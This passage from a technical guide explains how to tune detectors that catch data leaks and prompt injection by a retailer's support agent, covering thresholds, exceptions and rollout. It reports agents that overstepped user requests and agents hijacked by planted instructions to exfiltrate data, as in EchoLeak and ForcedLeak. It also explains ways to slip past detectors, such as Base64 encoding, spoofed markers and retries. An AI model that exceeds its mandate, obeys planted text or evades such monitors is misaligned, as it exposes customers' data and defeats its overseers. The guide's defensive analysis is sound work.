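(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so F ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true FPR were above 3/n, a test on n harmless calls would have less than a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. If the retailer runs such a test and sees none, it can therefore be 95% confident that the FPR is no higher than 3/n. A demonstration with 100 harmless emails and no false alarms is compatible with an FPR of up to 3%, or 900 false alarms a day at the retailer. To show with the same confidence that the FPR is at most 0.03%, the retailer needs 10,000 harmless calls without a false alarm.

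Each false alarm in the test increases the number of calls needed.

| False alarms in the test | Upper limit on FPR (95% confidence) | Harmless calls needed to certify 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 15,800 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 21,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 25,900 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 35,000 |

Ten thousand calls are often too few, because even a good detector can fail a test that allows no false alarms. A detector with a true FPR of 0.01% has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 10,000 calls. With 50,000 calls (less than two days' traffic), the retailer could allow eight false alarms and still certify an FPR of at most 0.03%. The same detector would then pass about 93% of the time.

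Small tests are also weak evidence that a detector is bad. AgentWatch's 5 blocks in 33 calls are consistent with a true block rate of about 5% to 32%. The 3/n rule applies to missed attempts as well, so a detector that catches all of 100 varied attempts could still have a recall as low as 97%.

### Correcting for nearly identical calls

All these limits assume independent calls, but a support agent sends many messages that are almost the same. Suppose the retailer's 10,000 test calls are 2,500 messages sent four times each. A detector gives identical copies the same score, so the retailer has effectively tested it on 2,500 calls. The limit becomes 3/2,500, or 0.12%, which is too high to certify 0.03%.

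For calls that are similar but not identical, statisticians use an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of calls in each group of similar calls, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated calls to 1 for identical ones. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 calls count as 4,000 independent calls and the limit is 0.075%. You can't estimate ρ from a test with no false alarms, so the cautious choice is to assume it is 1, which means counting groups instead of calls.

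An engineer can find the groups by replacing names, dates and numbers with placeholders and checking which messages become identical. The retailer should still count every copy when it estimates its daily workload, because a template that triggers the detector and goes out 3,000 times a day will produce 3,000 false alarms a day.

The details filled into a template can also change whether a detector flags it. A card-number rule might ignore an email with one 16-digit order number but flag the same email with another that happens to pass the Luhn check. The retailer should therefore test each of its most common templates separately, with many different names and numbers.

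### Separate thresholds for data types and destinations

A single threshold for all calls treats an email to a customer's own account like an email to a stranger. Suppose 1,000 of the 30,000 daily calls go to addresses belonging to neither a known customer nor the courier, and these calls include eight of the ten daily leak attempts. With a single threshold of 0.95, the retailer catches 6.2 attempts and gets 15 false alarms a day.

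The retailer could instead allow ten false alarms on the 1,000 unfamiliar addresses and five on everything else. If recall were then 85% for the first group and 45% for the second, it would catch 7.7 attempts a day with the same number of false alarms. The retailer should lower a threshold wherever one more false alarm would prevent the most harm, so it might accept more false alarms to catch a leaked card number than a leaked first name.

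Some products let you set the threshold yourself. Microsoft's *Detect and redact Personally Identifying Information in text* describes a preview feature for setting a minimum score for each type of data. Its sample request uses 0.9 by default, 0.8 for US Social Security numbers and 0.6 for people's names in English. These values illustrate the format and are not recommendations.

AgentWatch can apply a different threshold to tool results, and its documentation suggests 0.97 for injections. The customer's five false alarms scored between 0.914 and 0.997 against a threshold of 0.8, so a threshold of 0.97 would have removed some but not all of them. The retailer could still use a separate threshold for each kind of text the detector reads. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* similarly recommends separate filter settings for users' messages and the model's answers, because the risks differ.

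Each extra threshold has to be tested on its own set of attempts. If the retailer divides 200 attempts among ten groups, each group has only 20, too few to reliably distinguish 70% recall from 90%. The retailer can probably test no more than two or three groups of destinations well, plus a stricter rule for card numbers.

### Combining detectors

The retailer can require two detectors to agree before it acts, or act when either one fires. If the detectors make independent mistakes, with recalls R₁ and R₂ and false positive rates F₁ and F₂, the combined rates are:

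- both must fire: recall R₁R₂ and FPR F₁F₂
- either may fire: recall 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) and FPR 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

If two detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% FPR, requiring both to fire would give 81% recall and a 0.01% FPR. Requiring only one to fire would give 99% recall and an FPR of about 2%. The retailer would get three false alarms a day with the first rule and about 600 with the second.

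Real detectors don't make independent mistakes, because the same things confuse them. A customer who writes from a new email address may look suspicious to both a classifier and a language model. If two detectors have the same FPR, F, and a correlation of r between their false alarms, the chance that both flag a harmless call is

F² + rF(1 − F)

With r = 0.3, the two detectors would both flag 0.31% of harmless calls instead of 0.01%. The retailer would get 92 false alarms a day instead of three.

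Acting when either detector fires helps less if the two tend to miss the same attempts. With the same correlation between their misses, the combined recall is 96% instead of 99%. Attackers can lower it further by choosing methods that both detectors miss. For example, Google Cloud's Model Armor doesn't decode Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. A second detector with the same limitation would add little protection against an agent that encodes an address before sending it.

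The LlamaFirewall results suggest some overlap of this kind. If Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck had missed attacks independently, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded against both, based on their separate results. The actual figure was 1.8%, although chance could explain part of the difference.

One detector can cause another's false alarms. An earlier version of AgentWatch replaced personal data with a marker containing the word "REDACTED" before passing the text to the injection classifier. The classifier treated the marker as an attack and gave ordinary prompts scores near 1.000.

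The retailer should therefore run both detectors on the same recorded calls and count how often they fire together, instead of multiplying their separate rates. Detectors that use different information, such as a provenance tracker and an injection classifier, are likely to fire together less often.

### A cheap filter followed by a judge

Running a language model on all 30,000 daily calls would be slow and expensive. In a two-stage design, a cheap detector with a low threshold selects suspicious calls, and a language model judges only those. For the same reason, Speakeasy recommends narrowing what a judge reads, which it says also removes much of the traffic that causes false alarms.

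With the invented detector's threshold at 0.50, the first stage catches 91% of attempts and flags 4% of harmless calls, so the judge reads about 1,200 calls a day. Suppose that, of the calls it reads, the judge recognises 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The two stages together then catch 82% of attempts and raise 12 false alarms a day. The first detector alone, at the threshold for holds, catches 62% and raises 15 false alarms a day.

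The judge's 1% false-alarm rate has to be measured on calls that the first stage flagged, because harmless items that resemble attacks cause more false alarms than ordinary ones, as Abbasi and colleagues found. If the retailer's judge flagged 5% of the harmless calls it read instead of 1%, it would raise 60 false alarms a day. The judge also can't catch the 9% of attempts that the first stage missed.

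The retailer must also decide what happens when the judge fails to answer in time. Speakeasy's product can either let the call through or treat the failure as a match. If the judge failed on 1% of its 1,200 daily calls, holding each call it failed on would add about 12 false alarms a day.

### What "sensitivity" means in current products

Many products have a setting with levels such as low, medium and high, but the levels control different things. In some products, including Google Cloud's Model Armor, they set a minimum score. Model Armor uses them this way for prompt injections and harmful content, so its "Low and above" level flags anything with even a slight sign of a violation. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* instead defines "Low" as the strength of the filter, so that setting blocks only what the classifier rates with the highest confidence.

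The same company's filter for personal data has no such scale. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the user selects types of data and chooses whether to block, mask or only detect each one. The request format has no field for a threshold. The retailer can therefore turn off address detection but can't limit it to the most certain matches.

AgentWatch's "sensitivity" setting selects data by risk level. At "Low", the product refuses requests that contain high-risk data, such as card numbers, regardless of how confident the detector is. It masks other findings, such as email addresses.

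Microsoft Purview, which checks companies' documents and messages, rates each match by the amount of supporting evidence near it. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives low, medium and high confidence the values 65, 75 and 85. These values rank the evidence, so 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance that the match is real. Microsoft suggests requiring about 5 to 10 matches at high confidence, or at least 20 at low confidence. Those minimums may suit a spreadsheet of customers, but a rule that needs five matches would miss an email that sends one customer's address to a stranger.

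Choosing "Low" therefore has opposite effects in different products.

| Setting | Effect of choosing "Low" |
|---|---|
| Model Armor, minimum confidence | Flags the most |
| Bedrock Guardrails, content filter strength | Flags the least |
| Purview, confidence level | Flags the most |
| AgentWatch, blocking sensitivity | Blocks the least |

The name of the "minimumPrecision" setting in Microsoft's *Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Detection cognitive skill* can also mislead. The setting is a minimum confidence score and can't guarantee any particular precision on the user's traffic.

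Google's detector for personal data rates each match on a five-level scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". According to Google Cloud's *Match likelihood*, the level depends on signals such as checksums and nearby words, and the default minimum is "possible". In Model Armor's basic mode, though, the detector would miss names and home addresses at any setting, because it covers only six types of data: card numbers, US social security numbers, US tax identification numbers, financial account numbers and two kinds of Google Cloud credential.

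Checking for fewer data types can reduce false alarms, but can also remove protection the retailer needs. Cloudflare's *PII detection* warns that blocking every prompt containing personal data causes many false alarms, and suggests that a support chatbot might block card and Social Security numbers but ignore names and dates. That advice makes sense for what customers type, but would be a poor rule for the agent's outbound emails, where the leak the retailer most wants to stop is a name and address sent to the wrong person.

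Whatever the levels mean, the retailer can treat each one as a threshold, replay its recorded sessions at that level and measure recall and FPR. Before doing so, it has to check that the product reads outbound calls. AWS states that its personal-data filter doesn't check what a model writes into tool calls. At the retailer, that filter could mask an address in the chat but miss the same address in an email the agent sends.

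## Writing exceptions for single rules

An exception is a condition, set by the retailer, under which one rule does not fire even though its pattern matches. It creates a deliberate gap in detection, unlike the unintended gap left by a filter that skips tool calls. A good exception removes a large group of false alarms while hiding almost no leaks, which raising the threshold rarely achieves.

Suppose a rule flags customers' names and addresses in outgoing messages without checking the recipient. It gives the same score to an email confirming Dana's address to Dana as to one sending that address to a stranger, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold high enough to prevent the false alarm would also hide the leak, along with any leaks that other rules flagged with similar scores.

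In *Reducing false positives in AI workflows*, a blog post from a company that sells such rules, Gowda hesitates to call these alarms false positives, arguing that the detector usually works as designed and the policy covers too much. The remedy is then to change what the rule covers, not the detector.

### What an exception can match

| What it matches | Example at the retailer | How a leak could get through |
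|---|---|---|
| A value | The retailer's own returns address | Hardly at all, because the value is public |
| A pattern | Any number in the format of an order number | A card number fits the same format |
| A tool | Every email | The agent leaks by email |
| A destination | The courier's inbox | The agent sends the courier more than it needs |
| A user's role | Employees who investigate fraud | Planted text hijacks an agent working for one of them |
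| The state of the session | The customer has signed in and the email goes to the address on her account | An intruder changes that address first |

Exact values are the safest to exempt. In Microsoft's *Example 13*, a programmer gives Presidio a list containing "bing.com", and Presidio stops reporting that web address but still reports "microsoft.com". For its data scanner Macie, AWS suggests a list of fixed text for items that rarely change and share no pattern, such as sample data for tests, and a regular expression for items that do share one, such as a company's public phone numbers.

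Exceptions based on patterns are riskier. If the retailer's order numbers have 16 digits, about one in ten passes the checksum for card numbers and can set off the card rule. An exception for every 16-digit number would stop those alarms, but the rule would then miss all 16-digit card numbers. The retailer could instead look up each flagged number in its order database and exempt only the numbers it finds there.

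Google Cloud's *Modifying infoType detectors to refine scan results* describes exclusions based on a list of values, a regular expression, an overlapping type of data or a nearby word. Excluding overlaps removes duplicates, such as when the email address "206-555-0764@example.org" also counts as a phone number. Excluding by nearby words is a poor choice for an agent's messages, because the agent writes the words. If the retailer ignored card numbers that follow "order number", a hijacked agent could get a stolen card number past the detector by putting "order number" in front of it.

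An administrator can often combine conditions in one exclusion. Speakeasy's *Exclusion Rules* gives an example of an exclusion that ignores one employee's email address only when the email-address rule flagged it. If another rule flags the same text, the alarm remains. Each exclusion applies either to one policy or to every policy in the project.

These exclusions work only for detectors that produce reproducible matches. A language-model judge evaluates a whole message, so there is no fixed string to exempt. Speakeasy advises customers to change the judge's instructions or limit what it reads. The retailer should then replay its recorded sessions to test the change.

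Exceptions based on a user's role need particular care with agents. In the AppOmni test described earlier, the agent had an administrator's privileges while it followed instructions planted by a stranger. An exception for administrators would have exempted everything it did from the rule.

The list of exceptions can become a store of personal data. Speakeasy hides exempted values in its audit logs because the value is often the sensitive text that set off the alarm. The retailer can avoid listing a million email addresses by writing the exception as "the address on the customer's account" and looking up that address for each call.

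### Before the scan or after the match

An exception can either make the detector skip a call entirely or discard the match after the detector runs. Gowda describes both methods and notes that neither leaves a violation in the log.

Skipping the scan saves computing time, but afterwards nobody can tell what the detector would have found. If an exception acts after the match instead, the retailer can count the discarded matches, provided the software keeps them. In Speakeasy's product, a new exclusion also hides past alerts that match it, and deleting the exclusion brings them back. If the retailer discovers that an exception was hiding leaks, it can't recall the emails, but it can delete the exception and find out which customers to warn.

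The retailer should therefore discard matches after the scan when a call might contain customer data. It can skip the scan for calls that never do, such as a request for the courier's list of public holidays, if ordinary software sets the whole address and the agent can't add text to it.

Gowda also suggests ready-made exemptions for tool servers that the vendor hosts on its own platform. These save work, but a tool on a trusted server may still send data elsewhere, such as in an email or to a public page.

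### The older model in web firewalls

Website operators have dealt with this problem for years. The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of rules that web firewalls use to recognise attacks in requests to a website. The rules are generic, so they sometimes match a site's ordinary traffic. For example, a blog may let its writers use HTML, the code that formats web pages, but a firewall rule may treat HTML in a request as an attack.

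The operator first chooses one of the four levels of strictness described in the OWASP Core Rule Set's *Paranoia Levels*. Each level includes all the rules of the one below and adds more aggressive ones. Level 4 detects almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. As an example of a company policy, *Paranoia Levels* suggests at least level 2 for systems with names and addresses, and level 3 for financial data.

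A strict level, like a low threshold, affects the whole site at once. At the higher levels, a fresh installation can raise thousands of false alarms, according to netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*. The OWASP Core Rule Set project (2021) warned in a blog post that an operator who blocks traffic at a high level without tuning the rules will get complaints from customers, and management may then switch the rules off. It advised security staff to insist on many weeks for tuning before agreeing to level 4.

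Tuning means writing exclusions. The OWASP Core Rule Set's *False Positives and Tuning* explains that an exclusion can remove a whole rule or only stop the rule from reading one field. The exclusion can apply always or only to certain requests, such as those for a particular page or from a particular sender. The table orders four of the document's examples from broad to narrow and gives an invented equivalent of each for the retailer.

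| What the exclusion does | Web firewall | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a group of rules everywhere | All rules against database attacks, on a site without that kind of database | All personal-data rules for the agent |
| Removes one rule everywhere | A rule about the programming language PHP, on a site that doesn't use PHP | The card-number rule |
| Removes one field from one rule | The blog's text field, from the rule about HTML | The "order number" field, from the card-number rule |
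| Removes one field from one rule on one page | A text field, only on the page for new posts | The "order number" field, only in delivery emails |

The broad exclusions are safe for a website that doesn't use the technology under attack. They are seldom safe for a personal-data detector, because the retailer's agent does handle names, addresses and card details. The detector's exceptions will mostly belong in the lower half of the table.

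The maintainers advise against editing the rules directly, because the next update would overwrite the changes. They also point out that a false alarm can cause a leak. If someone's password looks like an attack, the firewall copies it into the log every time that person signs in. The retailer's alert log will likewise fill with customers' addresses unless the software masks them.

Ready-made packages of exclusions exist for popular software such as WordPress. For a site that runs several applications, the OWASP Core Rule Set maintainers recommend enabling each package only for the part of the site that runs the matching application. Similarly, the retailer should enable only the entries in a vendor's library of exceptions that cover tools its agent uses.

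### Three ways to remove 240 false alarms

The detector from the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, checks 30,000 outbound calls a day, catches nine of ten leaks and raises 300 false alarms. Suppose that 240 of the false alarms are emails to the customer's own address, that the other 60 involve other tools, and that six of the nine leaks it catches go out by email.

The retailer could exempt the email tool, or exempt only emails to the signed-in customer's address on file. It could also raise the threshold until 60 false alarms remain, which means an FPR of 0.2%. In the invented results used earlier to set the threshold, recall at that FPR was 73%, so the table assumes this detector would catch seven of the ten leaks.

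| Choice | Leaks caught per day | False alarms per day | Recall | Precision | Net saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 9 | 300 | 90% | 3% | $3,000 |
| Exempt the email tool | 3 | 60 | 30% | 5% | $1,200 |
| Raise the threshold | 7 | 60 | 70% | 10% | $3,200 |
| Exempt email to the address on file | 9 | 60 | 90% | 13% | $4,200 |

The last column is $500 for each leak caught minus $5 for each false alarm. These are the costs assumed earlier for a missed leak and for holding a harmless email.

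Exempting the email tool is worse than changing nothing because six leaks now get through, although it removes four-fifths of the false alarms and raises precision (the share of alerts that are real). The missed leaks produce no alerts, so a manager who looks only at precision and the number of alerts would think the detector had improved.

The $3,000 figure for changing nothing is optimistic, because it depends on reviewers spending 25 hours a day on false alarms and still recognising every leak. The other three choices are easier to compare because each leaves 60 false alarms. Of these, the narrow exception catches two more leaks than the higher threshold and six more than the exemption for all email.

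At these costs, an exception is worthwhile only if it removes at least 100 false holds for every leak it hides. The exemption for all email removes only 40 per leak. If each false alarm blocked an email and cost $50, removing ten per leak would be enough. An exemption weakens a policy unless everything it covers is safe, although Gowda claims that exemptions don't weaken a policy.

Even with the narrow exception, there would be 60 false alarms, and the employee has time for only 15 along with the nine real ones. The retailer would still have to raise the threshold a little, but only enough to remove three in four of the remaining false alarms, instead of 19 in 20 of the original 300, so it would miss fewer leaks.

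### Closing the gaps in the narrow exception

Recall is 90% only if none of the six email leaks goes to the signed-in customer's own address. But anyone can open an account, so an attacker could sign in as himself, persuade the agent to look up Dana's orders, and have it email them to the address on his account. If two of the six email leaks worked this way, the exception would hide both, and recall would fall to 70%, the same as with the higher threshold.

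The exception must therefore also require that all the personal data in the email comes from the recipient's own record, which provenance tracking can check. Some harmless emails would fail this check, such as one telling a customer that her gift has reached a friend. If 20 of the 240 did, the retailer would get 80 false alarms a day instead of 60, but it would catch all nine leaks again.

The address must also have been on the account before the chat began. Otherwise the exception would cover an address that an intruder had just added, as in the Instagram takeovers.

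Finally, the customer must be the only recipient. Otherwise, an agent could send Dana her own address and copy in a stranger. The exception should also apply only to the rule about names and addresses, so that a card number in the same email still raises an alarm.

When one exception covers most of a rule's false alarms, the rule probably lacks information it needs, in this case the recipient. If the retailer wrote the rule, it should eventually build these conditions into the rule itself. If a vendor wrote the rule, the conditions are better kept in the exception, where an update won't erase them.

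### How exceptions fail

Many exceptions fail because they are too broad. PromptArmor, a security company, advises users of Salesforce's business software not to approve wildcard web addresses that include sites where anyone can post content. An attacker can create a page on such a site, and the approval would cover it too. Administrators still have a reason to use wildcards, because since September 2025 Salesforce has required them to list every outside domain that its AI agents need. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, a missing entry can disrupt the service.

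An exception for even a single approved domain can be too broad if that domain passes data on. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions in an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send confidential data through an approved Microsoft service to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence of real attacks.

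Other exceptions are safe at first but become outdated. In the ForcedLeak demonstration, instructions planted in a web form made Salesforce's agent send customer data to a domain that was still on an approved list even though its registration had expired. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma, the security company that found the flaw, as saying that anyone could have bought the domain. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce took the domain back and limited its agents' output to an approved list of web addresses.

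ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to July 28, 2025 and the new restriction to September 8. The restriction is sensible, but it also depends on a list, so someone still has to remove domains when the company gives them up. The retailer would have the same problem if it changed couriers and left the old courier's inbox exempt.

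Two exceptions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous when combined. Suppose the retailer exempts the courier from its rule on names and addresses. It also exempts emails about returns from its rule on purchase history, because they have to list what the customer sent back. An email to the courier about a return falls under both exceptions, so no rule flags it even if it lists everything Dana has ever bought.

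Google Cloud applies the rules in the order the user lists them and warns that changing the order can change the results. Suppose the retailer ignored phone numbers inside email addresses, because the email rule would catch them, and later exempted all email addresses at one partner's domain. A customer's phone number used as an email address at that domain could then be sent without an alarm from either rule.

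An exception is also weak if it depends on something the attacker can change. If the retailer exempts emails marked "[TEST]" in the subject line because employees use them to test the agent, a hijacked agent can write the same marker. The retailer should instead use a fact that neither the agent nor the customer can alter, such as whether the session runs on the test system. Similarly, if an exception requires the customer to be signed in, the sign-in software should confirm this, because a line in the chat claiming that the customer passed a check isn't proof.

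### Exceptions in Claude Code's auto mode

The most detailed public account of such rules in use covers Claude Code, a coding assistant that can run commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for approval before running them. In auto mode, a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier makes most of these decisions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so planted text or a persuasive agent can't easily influence it.

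Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes more than twenty block rules in four groups. The groups cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example by turning off logs), acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or changing things other people use. The built-in exceptions are narrow. For example, the agent may install software packages the project already lists.

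The current settings guide from Anthropic gives the order in which these rules apply:

1. A hard block always stops the action.
2. A soft block stops it unless an exception or the user's request overrides the block.
3. An exception cancels a matching soft block.
4. A request from the user cancels a soft block if it names the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, for example.

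According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), sending code or secrets outside had become a hard block by August 2026. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, told to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

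| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases where the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Leaks missed, in 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the number of missed leaks. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

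On the retailer's 30,000 daily calls, an FPR of 0.4% would mean 120 false blocks a day, but the retailer allows at most ten. Claude Code can tolerate this rate because a block doesn't end the task. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. The software brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The retailer could copy this design by letting its agent remove the flagged data and resend the email.

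Retries also help an attacker. If each attempted leak had a 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier and the attempts were independent, a hijacked agent with three tries would get at least one leak through about 16% of the time. The retailer should therefore allow retries for over-sharing, but not when the recipient is unknown.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but applied an exception because it treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier accepted this as consent to overwrite history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes this and does more good than harm. At the retailer, an impersonator could give such consent, so sending one customer's data to someone else should be a hard block or a hold that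 only an employee can release.

Users write much broader exceptions than Anthropic does. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code on the command line had exempted some shell commands from approval. It found that 5% had exempted every command and another 43% had exempted a whole programming language, which is nearly as broad because a program can run almost any command. Auto mode ignores these broad exceptions while it is on.

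Narrow exceptions stay in force, but they can fail too. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows a certain command may also allow a destructive option its author didn't think of. The settings guide describes other problems that apply to any system of exceptions. A developer's own exception can override the organisation's soft block. A user who replaces the list of hard blocks without including the defaults removes the built-in rule against leaks. Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's own files, because a stranger's project could contain exceptions written to enable an attack.

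Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the decline suggests that a retailer's employee who approves held emails all day may catch fewer bad ones as the day goes on.

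Two outside firms attacked auto mode. After Apollo Research found successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never received, which makes the improvement more credible. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attacks per model succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence about the classifier. Also, by the rule for tests without failures, 72 independent scenarios can't exclude a success rate of about 4%.

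### A template for an exception

An exception that nobody owns tends to stay in place forever. The retailer can require a short record for each exception and refuse to activate any whose record has an empty field. The record below is for the email exception in the worked example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named employee on the support software team, with a deputy |
| Reason | Emails to customers' own addresses cause 240 of 300 false alarms a day |
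| Scope | Only the rule on names and addresses, and only if the customer has signed in, she is the only recipient, her email address was on the account before the chat, and all personal data in the email comes from her record |
| Test | Replay recorded calls with and without the exception, then run one staged leak for each condition |
| Expiry date | 90 days from approval, or earlier if the sign-in process or the email tool changes |

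The reason should include a number, so the owner can later check whether the problem still exists. If the retailer improves the rule and these emails cause only five false alarms a day, the exception is no longer worth its risk.

Each staged leak should break exactly one condition of the exception. One email would send Dana another customer's address, a second would send Dana's address to an email account added during the chat, and a third would copy in a stranger. If one raises no alarm, the engineers know which condition doesn't work. They also need a wider set of attacks that nobody designed around the exception. An exception that hides none of 60 varied email leaks could still hide up to 5% of such leaks.

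The right expiry date for an exception depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. Suppose one exception in twenty goes out of date each month. After a year without review, nearly half would be out of date, but after 90 days only about 14% would be. When an exception expires, the rule should start flagging the calls it covered again. That would bring back 240 false alarms in a day, so the owner should get a reminder two weeks earlier and repeat the tests before renewing the exception.

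## Running the detector after launch

A detector that passes every test on recorded calls can still fail in live use, where the agent reacts to blocks, reviewers get tired and engineers add new tools. The retailer should therefore first only log the detector's matches, then hold flagged calls for approval, and block calls only when live results justify it.

### From logging to blocking

The thresholds and rates below come from the invented results used earlier to set the threshold.

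| Stage | What happens to a flagged call | False alarms per day | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, for one week | Calls scoring 0.95 or more go out, and an employee reads them the same day | 15 | The live false alarms match those in the replay |
| Hold, for four weeks | The same calls wait for an employee | 15 | At most ten harmless calls a day score 0.97 or more, and employees release too many real leaks |
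| Block | Calls scoring 0.97 or more never go out, and those from 0.95 to 0.97 wait | 9 blocks and 6 holds | – |

A week of logging covers 210,000 calls and should produce about 105 false alarms, give or take 20. If the retailer gets 200, the detector's live input probably differs from the recordings. Logging for longer would give a more precise rate, but leaks get through while the detector only logs. Holding flagged calls would stop about six leaks a day, so at $500 per leak, each extra day of logging costs about $3,000.

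During the hold stage, an employee reviews about 21 calls a day, six of which are real leaks. If she releases 252 harmless calls scoring 0.97 or more over 28 days, that averages nine a day, and the true rate could plausibly be about ten, which just meets the limit for blocking. The earlier test on new data suggested 11 a day. If live traffic matches that result, the retailer should block only calls scoring 0.99 or more, where it expects three false blocks a day.

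Blocking also has to cost less than holding. Among calls scoring 0.97 or more, the retailer expects 5.5 leaks and nine harmless calls a day. A false block costs $45 more than a false hold, so blocking the nine harmless calls adds $405 a day. A leak that the employee wrongly releases costs $500. Blocking is therefore cheaper if she releases more than about 15% of the leaks (405 / (5.5 × 500)).

Many companies run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which monitors what employees send out, but rarely use it to block anything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Of those whose organisations had lost data, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes this as 16% of "reported detections", which is a broader claim. The survey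 figure covers only the most significant incidents, so it leaves out routine blocks and is little evidence of how many leaks DLP stops overall. Jazz, the survey's partner, sells a competing product and advertises that rule-based DLP is broken. Still, the survey attributes weak enforcement to false positives and pressure from the business, and the retailer would face both.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

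Recent studies suggest that people release far more than 15% of the unsafe actions they review. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. In one request, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

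| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

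Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The volunteers judged only 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, so they had little time to get tired or start expecting every request to be harmless. A reviewer who judges requests all day could do worse.

The retailer has time for the slower screens, because 21 decisions at 39 seconds each take less than 15 minutes. Each screen should show whose data the email contains, who would receive it, and whether the recipient's address was on the customer's account before the chat.

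Showing users fewer approval prompts isn't enough to stop an agent from overstepping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those seven. People who wrote standing rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, but the share of overreaching actions they let through was 20 percentage points higher. They mostly chose "ask me" as their rule, then approved the action when asked.

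Developers who use Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic's paid testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

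Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action without an approval prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Security teams leave many alerts uninvestigated. In a Ponemon Institute survey reported by TechSpective (2026), the average organisation got 4,330 alerts a day and left 63% uninvestigated. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes a survey of 250 professionals in which the figure was 28%. Two in five of those respondents had disabled or considered disabling a detection rule because they couldn't keep up with its alerts. Companies that sell AI tools for investigating alerts paid for both surveys, and the large gap between the results suggests that the exact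 percentages aren't reliable. But Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts.

The retailer's reviewer has an easier job than the analysts in one large security operation. Real leaks make up 29% of her alerts, while only about 0.01% of the operation's daily alerts were linked to true attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). The retailer still needs a rule for emails that nobody reviews in time. If it released them automatically and the reviewer did not review 28% of her alerts in time, nearly two leaks a day would go out.

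### Why missed leaks stay invisible

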